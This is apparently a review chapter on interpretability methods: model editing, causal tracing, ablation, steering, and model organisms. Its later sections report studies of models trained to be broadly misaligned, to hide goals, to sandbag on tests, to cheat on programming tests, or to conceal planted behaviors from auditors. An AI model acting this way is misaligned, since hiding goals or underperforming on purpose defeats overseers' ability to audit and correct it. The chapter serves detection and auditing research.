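The new matrix maps k exactly to v. The matrix C describes which keys are common in ordinary text, and including it keeps the change to other memories small. On a standard test, this method (called ROME) produced the desired answer 99.8% of the time. But ordinary fine-tuning of a single layer did so 99.6% of the time, so the edit's success alone isn't much evidence for the theory behind it.

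Hase and colleagues, whose experiments on GPT-J came up earlier, found that tracing barely helps predict which layer to edit, although it should if it finds where a fact is stored. At layer 6, which ROME normally edits in that model, the correlation between how strongly tracing pointed to the layer and how well the edit worked was −0.13. At most other layers it was close to zero. Across all the kinds of edit they tried, including erasing and strengthening facts, tracing explained at most another 3.2% of the variation in success beyond what the choice of layer explained.

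Hase and colleagues still see some value in tracing. On average, ROME works better at the last token of the subject, where tracing pointed. They think tracing shows where a model carries information about a fact, while editing depends on where a change can override that information, which may be possible at many layers. Makelov and colleagues showed that a ROME edit is roughly equivalent to changing an MLP's activations along one direction, and that this change stops working without the part of the direction that can't affect the output by itself. This suggests that an edit could override the information through a normally inactive pathway in an MLP that never stored the fact.

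### What a successful edit shows

In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) tested whether a successful edit is evidence of where a behavior is located in a model. They studied truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads, using questions that people often answer wrongly because of misconceptions. An earlier method used probes to pick the 16 heads whose activations best distinguished true answers from false ones, then added a fixed direction to each head's activations.

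With this method, editing the 16 chosen heads worked much better than editing 16 random ones (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸), which at first suggested that the location mattered. But the probes and the added directions came from the same activations, so the edits may have worked badly in the random heads only because the directions there were poor.

Wang and Veitch therefore trained the best edit they could find for each set of heads. Trained edits to the chosen heads made the model about as truthful and informative as training all the heads did, but trained edits to random heads often worked just as well. Wang and Veitch then tried 24 random heads one at a time. Five of these heads each matched the full training on their own, though none of the five had stood out in the probe results.

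This result covers one trait in one fairly small model, and the chosen heads did retain a slight advantage on multiple-choice questions. But it shows that a successful edit, even to a single head, isn't enough to locate a behavior, because a trained edit can add something new to a model instead of changing what was already there. The more freedom the edit has, the less we can learn from its success about the part of the model it was applied to.

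Anyone who wants to control a behavior should therefore compare edits at many places, including random ones, and choose the edit that works best with the fewest side effects. The best place to edit may not be where the model normally produces the behavior. Monitoring a model is harder, because if changes to many different heads can make it less truthful, watching only the few heads that best reveal truthfulness today could miss a change elsewhere.

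### Testing a whole explanation

The experiments so far mostly test whether a component matters. A stricter experiment tests whether a proposed explanation of what the component does is correct. The researcher writes the explanation as a simple algorithm, matches each step to a part of the model, and uses the algorithm to predict the model's output after a swap. Swaps used in this way are called interchange interventions.

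For GPT-2 small, the algorithm could be "check whether the repeated name came first or second, then answer with the other name". The repeated name came second in "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and first in "When Anna and Tom went to the store, Anna gave a drink to". If some direction stores only this position, copying its value from the Anna sentence into the Mary sentence should make the model answer "John". This is a demanding prediction because the model would not normally answer "John" for either sentence. If the direction stored the answer itself, the swap would produce "Tom".

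Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps that give the predicted result. Wu and colleagues got about 70% for a direction in the residual stream after layer 8, so position explains much of what happens there but not everything. Each head they tried alone in that layer scored 0%, and they needed several heads together to do better, a result they would have missed by patching one component at a time.

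A high score can still support an uninteresting explanation. Makelov and colleagues also searched for directions that change a model's answer about a fact, using a single pair of facts for each search. Wu and colleagues point out that the effect of such a direction could perfectly match the algorithm "give the other prompt's answer" on that pair and fail on every other fact. They recommend using many examples to find a direction, then testing it on new ones.

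Causal abstraction turns this kind of test into a definition. Suppose an explanation matches a variable V in an algorithm H to activations A in a network N. Then for every pair of inputs b and s, it requires

N(b, with A copied from s) = H(b, with V copied from s)

*Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) defines the relation in this way, over all pairs of inputs. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) also covers variables spread over several parts of a network. The definition states what an explanation must get right, but nobody can test every pair of inputs to a language model. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) notes that researchers aim for an approximate match when they study large models. Even an exact match may not be unique, since Wu and colleagues show that the small three-value network fits more than one algorithm.

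Causal scrubbing, which Lawrence Chan and colleagues introduced in 2022, tests whether an explanation leaves anything out. If an explanation implies that some difference between inputs doesn't matter to a component, the researcher replaces the component's activations with those from a random input that differs only in that way. For example, suppose an explanation claims that the S-inhibition heads pass on only the position of the repeated name. The researcher would replace their activations with those from any sentence where the repeated name is in the same position, and would use unrelated sentences to replace the activations of heads that the explanation treats as irrelevant. If the model does worse, the explanation has missed something. In this example the model probably would do somewhat worse, because Wang and colleagues found that the S-inhibition heads also pass on some information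 about the name itself.

An explanation can pass this test by being vague. If every detail of every activation matters under the explanation, there is nothing to replace, so the model's performance can't fall. An explanation can also pass because two of its mistakes cancel out. Combining several kinds of evidence therefore helps. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes the evidence for a circuit as strong if patching restores the behavior, removing the circuit destroys it, a simpler replacement preserves it, and the effect carries over to new examples.

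Wang and colleagues designed a set of new examples to make the model fail. The circuit finds the answer by detecting a repeated name, so repeating both names should cause errors. They inserted an extra sentence, such as "Mary had a good day", after the two names are introduced and before John gives something away. The model then gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, the rate was 0.4%, so the added length didn't cause the errors. The prediction was correct, but the S-inhibition heads also attended to the second "Mary", which the original analysis hadn't covered.

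## Ablation and steering

Patching inserts a value from another run into a model. Ablation removes a component's output, or replaces it with something uninformative, to test how the model performs without it. Steering adds a chosen direction to the activations to push the model's behavior one way. Ablation and steering are easy to carry out and leave the weights unchanged, but their results depend on details that are easy to overlook.

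### What takes the component's place

Later layers expect numbers from every component, so a researcher who removes one has to put something in its place.

| Ablation | What replaces the output | What the model keeps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Zero | Zeros | Nothing from the component |
| Mean | The component's average output over a set of prompts | Whatever is the same for every prompt in the set |
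| Resample | Its output on another, randomly chosen prompt | The same common part, plus details of the wrong prompt |
| Uniform attention | What a head would output if it attended equally to all tokens so far | Information from those tokens, but not the head's choice among them |

In all four cases, everything the model computed before the component stays the same, and later components work with the altered activations.

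*Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) uses uniform attention to test whether a model's recovery from corrupted text depends on particular heads. Under uniform attention, the fifth token, for example, divides its attention equally among itself and the four tokens before it.

Zero ablation tests whether a model needs a component's output at all, while mean ablation tests whether it needs the variation in that output across prompts. The same component can therefore look important under one and unimportant under the other. Suppose a component outputs 10 on every prompt, and later components rely on that 10. Replacing the output with zero breaks the model, but replacing it with its mean changes nothing, because the mean is also 10. The massive activations in LLaMA2-7B behaved much like this.

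Mean and resample ablation remove only information that varies across the prompts, so their effect depends on which prompts researchers choose. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) describes this as an advantage, because researchers can study one language task without disrupting general grammar. But the choice of prompts can also make a component seem to have no effect. For example, mean ablation removes a signal that the text is English if half the prompts are in French, but not if they are all in English.

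Zero ablation tends to make more components look necessary than mean ablation does. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) reports that a smaller model cut out of a larger one needed more components to perform well when the rest were replaced with zeros instead of their average values. In image classifiers, however, *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) found zero ablation significantly less damaging than mean ablation, possibly because many units in such networks output zero on most images, which makes zero a more typical value for them than the average.

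### Missing information and wrong information

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways that ablating a component can harm a model's performance. The ablation can delete information the model needs, or it can insert misleading information, which they call spoofing. Only the harm from deletion shows how much the component's information matters.

To reduce spoofing, they replace a component's output with whichever constant does the least harm on the task:

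a* = the constant a that minimizes the average loss when the component always outputs a

The loss here measures how far the ablated model's predictions are from the original model's. A constant can't carry information about a particular prompt, so this method removes as much of that information as zero, mean or resample ablation does. If one of those methods produces a higher loss, the difference must come from the value it inserts.

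Li and Janson tested this on GPT-2 small, which had to choose between "Mary" and "John". For the median component, the best constant did only 11.1% as much harm as zero ablation, 17.7% as much as resampling and 33.0% as much as mean ablation. So for a typical component, most of the harm measured by those three methods came from inserting a bad value.

The choice of replacement value also changes which components look important. Li and Janson ranked components using each method, then compared those rankings with one produced by swapping in activations from a closely matched prompt. The rank correlation was 0.59 for zero ablation, 0.83 for mean ablation and 0.91 for the best constant.

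On a narrow task, however, replacing a component's output with the best constant can understate the component's importance. If the right answer to every prompt were "Paris", a constant could supply it, and a component that normally looks up the answer would seem unnecessary.

### Activations that no input produces

An intervention can also leave a network with a combination of activations that no input would produce. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a geometric example in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose two numbers describe a layer's activations, and inputs can produce any pair within a distance of 1 from (0, 0), but no others. Taking the first number from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is about 1.41 away from (0, 0) and so outside the natural range. They prove that for almost any shape of natural range,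 some swaps of this kind will land outside it.

They then checked three common methods on real models: shifting activations along an average difference, replacing them with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and swapping directions found by training. All three moved activations away from their natural distribution, even though such methods often change behavior as intended.

Unnatural activations do no harm if what makes them unnatural doesn't affect later layers. But they can also switch on a pathway that is normally inactive, which may then produce the output the researcher predicted. The misleading direction in GPT-2's MLP from the previous section is an example. They can also change behavior that the experiment doesn't measure. Grant and colleagues stress that the same shift can be harmless for one claim and harmful for another. An unusual intermediate step doesn't matter if the claim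 is only that later layers give a certain output, but it does matter if the claim is about that step.

In one experiment with a 7-billion-parameter model, researchers trained the swap to keep activations close to natural ones, and it was just as accurate. The method's success in that experiment therefore did not depend on unnatural activations.

### Self-repair

Removing a component can also change what later components do. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a 32-layer language model with 7 billion parameters as it completed 1,209 factual statements. They compared two measures of a layer's importance. The first was its direct effect, which is how much its output adds to the score of the model's preferred token if nothing else changes. The second was how much that score fell when they replaced the layer's output with its output on other prompts.

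For most prompts and layers, ablation had the smaller effect, although the researchers had expected it to have the larger one because it also deprives later layers of information. When they ablated attention layer 18 on one prompt, for example, attention layer 20 contributed more than before. MLPs in late layers, which normally lower the score of the preferred token, also lowered it less when an attention layer that raised the score was ablated. For middle layers, these two changes together restored about 70% of the lost score.

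Self-repair can occur without a backup component taking over. For attention layer 23, where the later response was most predictable, nearly all of that response came from MLPs lowering the score less than before.

Wang and colleagues had suggested that the backup heads in GPT-2 small might result from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. The model that McGrath and colleagues studied was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the only cause.

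In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) studied single heads in several model families, using ordinary text instead of a narrow task. They measured self-repair as the part of a head's direct effect that doesn't disappear when the head is ablated. If a head adds 0.5 to the right token's score and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, later parts of the model have made up for 0.3.

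They found self-repair in many heads in later layers, but it was incomplete on average and varied a lot between tokens. Sometimes the rest of the model overcompensated, and the model predicted the right token more strongly without the head than with it.

Some self-repair is just arithmetic. Before a model computes its final scores, it divides the residual stream by a measure of the stream's overall size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the division leaves everything else larger. Suppose the right token's score is 15, the head contributes 0.5 of that, and the division makes the rest 2% larger. The new score is

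(15 − 0.5) × 1.02 = 14.79

The score falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5, although no later component has responded to the loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average. They treat the figure as rough, partly because they had to cap extreme values.

The rescaling depends on the kind of ablation. Among the tokens where one head in Pythia-160M mattered most, the rescaling amplified the remaining scores on 91% with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. Zero-ablating another head in the same model sometimes raised the right token's score, even though that head had been helping.

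If ablating a component has only a small effect, other components may have compensated for its loss. Measuring the component's direct effect, or ablating the likely backups too, can help show whether this happened.

### Silenced and damaged brains

A large effect can also mislead. In *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015) injected a drug into five zebra finches to silence a brain region called Nif. The birds typically sang within 20 minutes, but their songs were badly degraded and resembled the babbling of young birds. Injecting the same dose just above Nif had no effect on the song, so the drug probably wasn't acting on a neighboring region.

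This is weaker evidence that Nif produces the song than it looks. Otchy and colleagues permanently destroyed Nif in five birds. The birds didn't sing for the next two days, so they couldn't have relearned the song by practicing, but their songs were close to normal when they started again.

Nif sends signals to HVC, a region that controls the timing of song. Otchy and colleagues recorded from HVC while destroying Nif on one side of the brain. In the four birds where they destroyed most of it, HVC activity dropped sharply and its pattern during song changed. Some of the first songs afterwards were badly degraded. Both the activity and the song then recovered, with the song reliably back to normal by the second day. HVC could apparently produce the song without Nif, but only after adjusting to the sudden loss of input.

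Otchy and colleagues call a region permissive if a behavior needs the region to be active but doesn't need any information from it. An instructive region supplies information or computation that the rest of the system lacks. Silencing Nif disrupts the song in either case, so silencing alone can't show which kind of region Nif is. The researchers found the same pattern in rats trained to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart. Silencing the motor cortex ruined the timing, but rats whose motor cortex had been permanently damaged could still do the task when tested days later.

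The lack of a lasting effect could also mislead someone into concluding that a normal bird's HVC doesn't depend on input from Nif. Redundancy causes a similar problem. *Methods matter*, a primer on such experiments, gives the example of two brain regions that can each trigger rapid eye movements. Permanent damage to either one impairs these movements only briefly, while damage to both has lasting effects. Someone who tested the regions one at a time, and only after the animals had recovered, might conclude that neither matters.

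Ablating part of a trained model resembles silencing Nif, because the remaining weights were trained alongside the missing part and have not been adjusted for its loss. The closest equivalent to the permanent damage is to remove the part and train the model further, or to train a model without it from the start, as researchers did with attention sinks. The comparison is inexact because the finches recovered without practice, whereas a model needs more training to recover beyond immediate self-repair.

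### Selective features with weak effects

Researchers often choose which parts of a model to ablate by how selectively each part responds to a concept. Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, tested how well this works in GPT-2 small, again using sentences where the model must choose between two names. Munigety trained a sparse autoencoder with 1,024 features on activations from layer 9, where the model is about to give its answer. For each of 16 names, at least one feature was strongly active when that name was the right answer (average activation of 30 to 52) and nearly inactive when it was the wrong one (0 to 7).

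Removing one of these features lowered the logit difference by about 0.7, from about 3.8, on prompts where the answer was the name that feature responds to, and made almost no difference on other prompts. The features therefore affect the model's preference for the names they respond to, but only modestly. When Munigety removed fifteen of them together, the average logit difference fell from 3.71 to 3.33, and the model still chose the right name 98.4% of the time.

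Munigety concludes that the model has redundant ways to do the task. That is plausible, but removing fifteen features is a weaker test than it seems. The ten most selective features each respond to a different name. If the others do too, each prompt loses only one feature that matters much for its answer. In line with this, accuracy fell to 98.4% after Munigety removed a single feature, and removing more didn't lower it further. A better test of redundancy would remove every feature that carries information about the same name. The fifteen features also accounted for only 31% of the variation in the activations, so much of the same information could be in the rest.

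Across ten features, the more selective ones tended to have smaller effects when removed (correlation −0.56). The feature for "Sid" was 321 times as active when Sid was the answer as when Sid was the wrong name, but removing it lowered the logit difference by only 0.34. For "Jane", the ratio was 19 and the drop was 1.16.

With so few features, a correlation this strong would occur by chance about 9% of the time, and it shrinks to about −0.24 without "Sid" and "Eve". The ratio is also an odd measure, since it can be huge just because a feature barely activates for the wrong name. So the study doesn't show that selective features generally have weaker effects, but it gives no support to using selectivity to predict influence.

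### Steering gives a handle

Steering replaces a model's activations h at some layer with

h′ = h + a·v

where v is a direction, often the difference between the average activations with and without a trait, and a sets how hard to push. A negative a pushes the model away from the trait.

If adding v changes a behavior, v can be used to control that behavior, but the model may not normally use v to produce it. Suppose a model's output is the sum of two activations, h₁ and h₂. On ordinary inputs, h₁ varies and h₂ is always 0. Adding 3 to either one raises the output by 3, so both work equally well for steering, but only h₁ carries information from ordinary inputs to the output. To find out whether a model normally uses a direction, a researcher also has to check that activations vary along it on ordinary inputs and that removing this variation changes the behavior.

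In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2026) steered Llama 2 7B Chat on 36 sets of multiple-choice questions about its behavior and personality, using seven types of prompt to calculate the vectors. Vectors for the same trait pointed in different directions depending on the type of prompt, but they worked about equally well. At most one of them could be the single direction that the model uses for the trait, and their success at steering doesn't show which one.

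### How reliably steering works

A steering vector can work on average and still fail on individual examples. Braun cites earlier studies in which steering had little effect on some examples and pushed others in the wrong direction. In Braun's experiments, steering was more reliable when the differences between the paired examples used to calculate the vector pointed in similar directions, and when examples with and without the trait lay further apart along the vector. Braun argues that steering is unreliable because a single straight direction is often a poor approximation of how a model represents a trait.

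Suppose a model's activations for the twelve months lie on a circle. The straight line from January to July passes through the center, which isn't near any month, while the route around the circle passes through April. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) compares ordinary steering, which moves along a straight line, with a method that follows the curve and so keeps the activations among those the model normally produces.

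Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, tried to reproduce a well-known Anthropic result on an open model, Llama 3.1 8B. Anthropic had used sparse autoencoders to find features in Claude 3 Sonnet that seemed to represent recognizable concepts, then steered the model by strengthening or weakening them. Ronge and colleagues used publicly available autoencoders whose features a language model had labeled.

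Llama normally continued "My favorite drink is" with cocktails, but strengthening a coffee feature from layer 18 made it write about coffee instead. Weakening the feature removed coffee from a sentence about Swedish breakfasts. Features for sadness and for making lists also had the effects their labels suggested.

Other features were less predictable. Slightly strengthening a tennis feature changed the model's favorite sport from baseball to soccer, and it took a larger increase to produce tennis. The strengths that worked varied by feature, from 2 for coffee to 15 for lists. Steering in early layers tended to produce chaotic text, while steering in late layers often had little effect.

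Some labels were also wrong. A feature in layer 29 labeled "references to coffee" responded to the letters "coff", including in "coffin". When Ronge and colleagues suppressed it in a sentence about a funeral, the model wrote "casket" instead of "coffin". Two other features, in layers 6 and 19, had exactly the same label but behaved differently when used for steering.

These are hand-picked examples, so they show that such failures are easy to find but not how common they are. Ronge and colleagues also couldn't test Claude 3 Sonnet itself, and its features may be more reliable. Even so, someone who wants to steer a new model can't assume that a feature with the same label, steered at the same strength, will have the same effect as it did in another model.

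### Controls for ablation and steering

The most basic control is to make the same change to randomly chosen components or directions, because the damage may have little to do with the component a researcher picked. Elazar and colleagues found that erasing grammatical relations from BERT severely damaged its performance, but removing the same number of random directions did nearly as much damage.

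The random change should also be about as large as the real one. A randomly chosen head may contribute so little that removing it would barely affect the model, so the control heads should have outputs similar in size to the tested head's. For steering, the random vectors should have the same length as v. When comparing two steering methods, researchers can adjust the strength of each until both change the target behavior by the same amount, then see which does more damage to the model's other behavior.

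A study that measures how much steering damages a model's general abilities is hard to interpret unless it also reports how much steering changed the intended behavior. Anthropic tested 29 features and found that moderate steering barely changed the model's score on a general knowledge test. Ronge and colleagues point out that a feature could leave the score nearly unchanged because steering with it has little effect on anything.

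A good ablation study uses more than one kind of ablation. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) relies mainly on zero ablation, but it repeats its main experiments with mean ablation because zero is an arbitrary value for a component. If a component matters only under zero ablation, the model may depend only on a constant output from it, or the zeros may have pushed later layers into an unnatural state. Rushing and Nanda suggest avoiding zero ablation or holding the final rescaling fixed, which keeps the model closer to its normal state.

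Finally, researchers should test the intervention on inputs they didn't use to find the component or direction. Rewording the prompts, for example, roughly halved the effect of removing Munigety's features, even though the features still responded to their names. The most useful new inputs are those where rival explanations predict different results. A sentence about a coffin at a funeral can show whether the feature in layer 29 responds to coffee or to the letters "coff", because it contains the letters but isn't about coffee.

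## Testing structural claims on models with a known trait

Ablation and steering test what a structure does inside one model. To learn whether a structure accompanies a trait across models, researchers need several models with known traits, and the easiest way to get these is to train them. A model organism is a model deliberately trained to have a particular trait, such as flattering users or hiding a goal, so that other people can check their methods against a known answer.

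### Hits and false alarms

Suppose a researcher thinks a certain direction in a model's activations is a sign of flattery. She could train ten copies of the model on conversations in which the assistant flatters the user, and ten controls on conversations about the same topics without flattery. If she compared the models trained to flatter with the original model instead, any side effect of extra training would look like a sign of flattery.

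Say she finds the sign in nine of the ten flatterers and two of the ten controls. Then

hit rate = 9/10 = 90%

false-alarm rate = 2/10 = 20%

With so few models, both numbers are rough. The 95% confidence interval is about 55% to nearly 100% for the hit rate and about 3% to 56% for the false-alarm rate. The real uncertainty is larger because all twenty models were made from the same original model and may share its peculiarities.

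She also can't tell from these rates alone how likely a flagged model is to be a flatterer. If 1 in 100 models outside the experiment flatters users, then 1,000 models include 10 flatterers, and the sign flags 9 of them. It also flags 198 of the other 990, so only 9 of the 207 flagged models (4%) are flatterers.

Next she removes the direction from the ten flatterers. If flattery drops from 60% of answers to 10%, while removing a random direction of similar size leaves it at 58%, these models need the direction to flatter people. If flattery stays at 60%, the direction may still be a useful sign, but she has no evidence that it produces the flattery.

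### Broad misbehavior after narrow training

The best-studied model organisms come from a discovery that Jan Betley and colleagues made in 2025. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws, and it began to give malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with code, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) recounts their well-matched control, in which they presented the same flawed code as material for a security course and most of the broad misbehavior disappeared.

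Edward Turner and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect in much smaller models, down to 0.5 billion parameters. A model with 14 billion parameters gave misaligned answers 40% of the time and coherent answers 99% of the time. They trained each published model on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or encouragement of extreme sports.

Anna Soligo and colleagues (2025) looked for a direction behind the misbehavior in a similar organism by taking the difference between its average activations on misaligned and aligned answers. Adding this direction to the original model's activations made the model misaligned. Nadaf reports that removing it at every layer cut the organism's misaligned answers from 17% to 0.25%, while removing it at layer 24 alone cut them to 4%. Removing the same direction also reduced misalignment by 90% and 78% in organisms trained on other data by other methods.

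A direction that reflected only one dataset shouldn't transfer like this. But Soligo and colleagues made all these organisms from one released model, so the result doesn't show that other models would have a similar direction.

The organisms also behave similarly. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports misalignment rates of 26.8% for a medical organism, 34.5% for a financial one and 27.3% for a sports one. It also pairs each of 50 bad answers from the medical organism with a good answer. Training had shifted the financial organism towards the bad answer in all 50 pairs and the sports organism in 49.

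### Persona features in GPT-4o

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI ran an experiment much like the one with the flatterers. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight areas, such as health, law and car maintenance, with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. They trained copies of GPT-4o on each set of answers, and others on secure or insecure code. The copies trained on wrong answers or insecure code became broadly misaligned, unlike the controls trained on correct answers or secure code.

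To find a structural sign, researchers used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features. They took the 1,000 features whose activity rose most after the bad training and added each one to the original GPT-4o. Then they kept the ten that caused the most misalignment without making more than 10% of answers incoherent.

The strongest feature was a "toxic persona" feature, which responds to quotations from morally dubious characters and to jailbreaks that ask the model to play a role. Adding it made GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it made the misaligned copies behave better. Its activity also rose more in every misaligned copy than in any aligned one.

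That is a hit rate of 100% and a false-alarm rate of 0%, but the researchers had ranked the features using some of the same misaligned copies, so the sign might be less accurate on new ones. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features and steering effects in four open-weight models. Steering with single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in aligned models and brought misaligned ones back to nearly their original rates.

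It isn't always clear what should count as a false alarm. The OpenAI researchers also trained GPT-4o on mixtures of good and bad answers. The toxic persona feature became more active when only 5% of the answers were bad, although these models still scored 0% for misalignment. Misalignment appeared at 25% bad answers for health advice and 75% for code. The researchers see the feature as a possible early warning, which is reasonable because larger shares of bad answers did cause misalignment. But someone who used the feature to decide which models were already misaligned would have been wrong about those trained on 5% bad answers.

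The feature also explains only part of the misbehavior. Adding it to GPT-4o made the model recommend illegal acts more often but did not increase factual errors, and no single feature reproduced the mix of misbehavior in any of the misaligned copies.

### Removing the directions during training

Soligo and colleagues removed their direction from a model organism after its training was finished. Nadaf also tested whether misalignment could develop without certain directions, which he found before any bad training. He ran the same answers through Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and once after a prompt describing the speaker as cautious. The differences in activations gave him a few directions for each of four subjects, and these overlapped far more than random directions would.

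| Intervention | Misaligned answers | Same intervention with random directions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bad training only | 27.7% | – |
| Directions removed throughout bad training | 0.0% | 27.5% |
| Directions removed after bad training | About a third fewer | No reduction |
| Directions added to the original model | Up to 45.4% | 0% |

The 0.0% is less impressive than it looks because the model also stopped giving the narrow bad advice in its training data, so it may have lost the ability to play a bad adviser at all. Nadaf didn't test whether it could still portray such a character on request, or whether its general abilities had suffered.

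The method of removing a direction also affects the result. Nadaf cites an experiment in which Drake and Eberstadt (2026) pushed a 7-billion-parameter model's activations away from a persona direction during training, instead of setting the component along that direction to zero. Misalignment rose from about 24% to about 51%, possibly because training overcompensated for the push. They ran each condition only once. In the same kind of training, removing a direction by setting its component to zero reduced misalignment.

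A control can also fail by showing the trait it is meant to lack. When Nadaf trained the Qwen model on Betley's code, the insecure version produced 1.8% to 5.2% misaligned answers and the supposedly harmless educational version produced 4.5% to 8.0%. A researcher comparing those two groups would have learned little about misalignment, however well the data were matched.

### How much internals help in an audit

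In the experiments so far, the researchers knew which trait they were looking for. But in an audit, one group plants a hidden behavior and another tries to find it. In a 2025 study by Samuel Marks and colleagues, three of four teams discovered that a model had a hidden aim of pleasing the system that scored its answers. Some teams found clues with sparse autoencoders, but they also had other methods, and four teams are too few to show how much examining the model's internals helped.

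A team did worse in another audit, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), where it had to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests. It classified one of five models correctly, then two of five after it got permission to train them. Probes looked promising, but the team had too little reason to trust them. Training was better at removing the behavior, since a single correct demonstration restored full performance in every sandbagging model.

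In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) measured the benefit of access to a model's internals on a larger scale. They planted 14 behaviors in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, a secret loyalty to Russia's interests and opposition to AI regulation. They planted each behavior in two ways and trained the models to hide it in two ways, giving 56 models. An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model 16 times with each set of tools and then made ten guesses about the hidden behavior.

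Using only ordinary chat, the investigator got one of the ten guesses right in 35.5% of runs. The table shows how the average result changed when the investigator also had one of five tools that use activations.

| How the model learned the behavior | How it learned to hide it | Change with internal tools |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Documents describing the behavior | From examples of discreet answers | +6.7 points (40.2% to 46.9%) |
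| Conversations showing the behavior | From examples of discreet answers | Less than 1 point |
| Documents describing the behavior | Also from confessions to avoid | −3.5 points |
| Conversations showing the behavior | Also from confessions to avoid | −3.8 points |

Better questioning raised the success rate more, to 58.0%. A second AI wrote many varied openings, which the model continued as plain text.

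One internal tool, steering the models towards honesty, lowered the overall success rate to 22.3% because the models often confessed to faults they didn't have and the investigator followed these false leads. Sparse autoencoders sometimes helped a lot. For one group of models that opposed AI regulation, they raised the number of successful runs from 1 to 8 out of 16, though a tool that used only prompts reached 15.

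The investigator also missed good evidence. For a model that cheated on programming tests, the autoencoder pointed to features about the format of programming problems, but the investigator kept asking general questions about code. A more capable investigator might get more out of the same tools. Since wrong guesses weren't penalized, these results show only how often the investigator identified the trait, not how often it would accuse a harmless model.

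### The traces of narrow training

Planted traits may be easier to find inside a model than other traits. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied 33 organisms based on seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, including some of Turner's. They ran each organism and the model it came from on 10,000 random web texts, and averaged the difference between the two models' activations at each of the first five tokens. These averages revealed the planted trait even though the texts were unrelated to it.

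For example, one organism had learned a preference for cats. When Minder and colleagues amplified the difference and asked the organism for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it wrote about "cozy cat coffee".

They gave this information to an AI investigator, which could also send five prompts to the organism and the original model. The investigator identified the general purpose of the training for 91% of the organisms, and for 82% when it had the information but no prompts. An investigator without the information did so for only 39%, even with 50 prompts.

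Minder and colleagues think the organisms overfit. Every training example concerns the same subject, so a model can do better on them by representing that subject whatever the input. To test this, they replaced the activations along the difference with those of the original model, using organisms based on three different models. On average, the organisms then did worse on their training data for all three models and better on ordinary text for two of them.

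Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left few or no such traces. A sign could therefore score very well on model organisms by detecting narrow training, but miss the same trait in a model that acquired it during broad training. Matched controls only partly solve this. If the models trained to flatter learned from a narrow set of conversations, the sign may be a trace of that set, which other flattering models wouldn't have.

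This objection applies less to Nadaf's directions, since he found them before the bad training. But he tested them on planted misalignment, so they could still matter less for misalignment that develops in other ways.

The size of the benefit in this study also depends on having the original model for comparison. AuditBench's investigator looked inside each model without this comparison, which may partly explain why its internal tools helped so little. Developers can compare versions of their own models, but outsiders often can't.

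### More realistic organisms

The simplest remedy is to mix ordinary text into the training data. When Minder and colleagues added one ordinary text for every ten about the planted trait, the traces became much weaker. With equal amounts of each, their investigator could no longer reliably identify the trait. In one model, mixing also weakened the trait itself, which alone would make it harder to find.

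In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained 61 model organisms with about 1 billion parameters to believe false facts about baking, prefer Italian food or bring up submarines in military discussions. To control for differences in behavior, they adjusted the training so that organisms with the same quirk showed it about equally often, mostly to within six percentage points. Then they measured how often an investigator could identify the quirk with an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

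Mixing in an equal amount of unrelated data made identification clearly harder in two of eight comparisons, clearly easier in two, and made little difference in four. So mixing doesn't reliably make the test more realistic, and the effect Minder and colleagues saw may not carry over to other quirks and training methods.

Two other ways of training in a quirk made it much harder to find. One mixed the quirk into the data for the model's normal preference training. The other was distillation, in which a fresh model learns from the answers of an existing model organism.

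| How the organism got its quirk | How often the investigator identified it |
| --- | --- |
| Direct training, average of all methods | 41.1% |
| Quirk worked into a normal training stage | 10.8% |
| Distillation, average of all organisms | 16.3% |
| Distillation from organisms given extra preference training | 6.0% |

Training the same organisms on the same data in a different order changed the results little, so these gaps probably aren't due to chance. A hit rate measured on one kind of organism is therefore weak evidence about the hit rate on another kind, even if both behave alike. Szablewski and colleagues used small models with harmless quirks, and results might differ for larger models.

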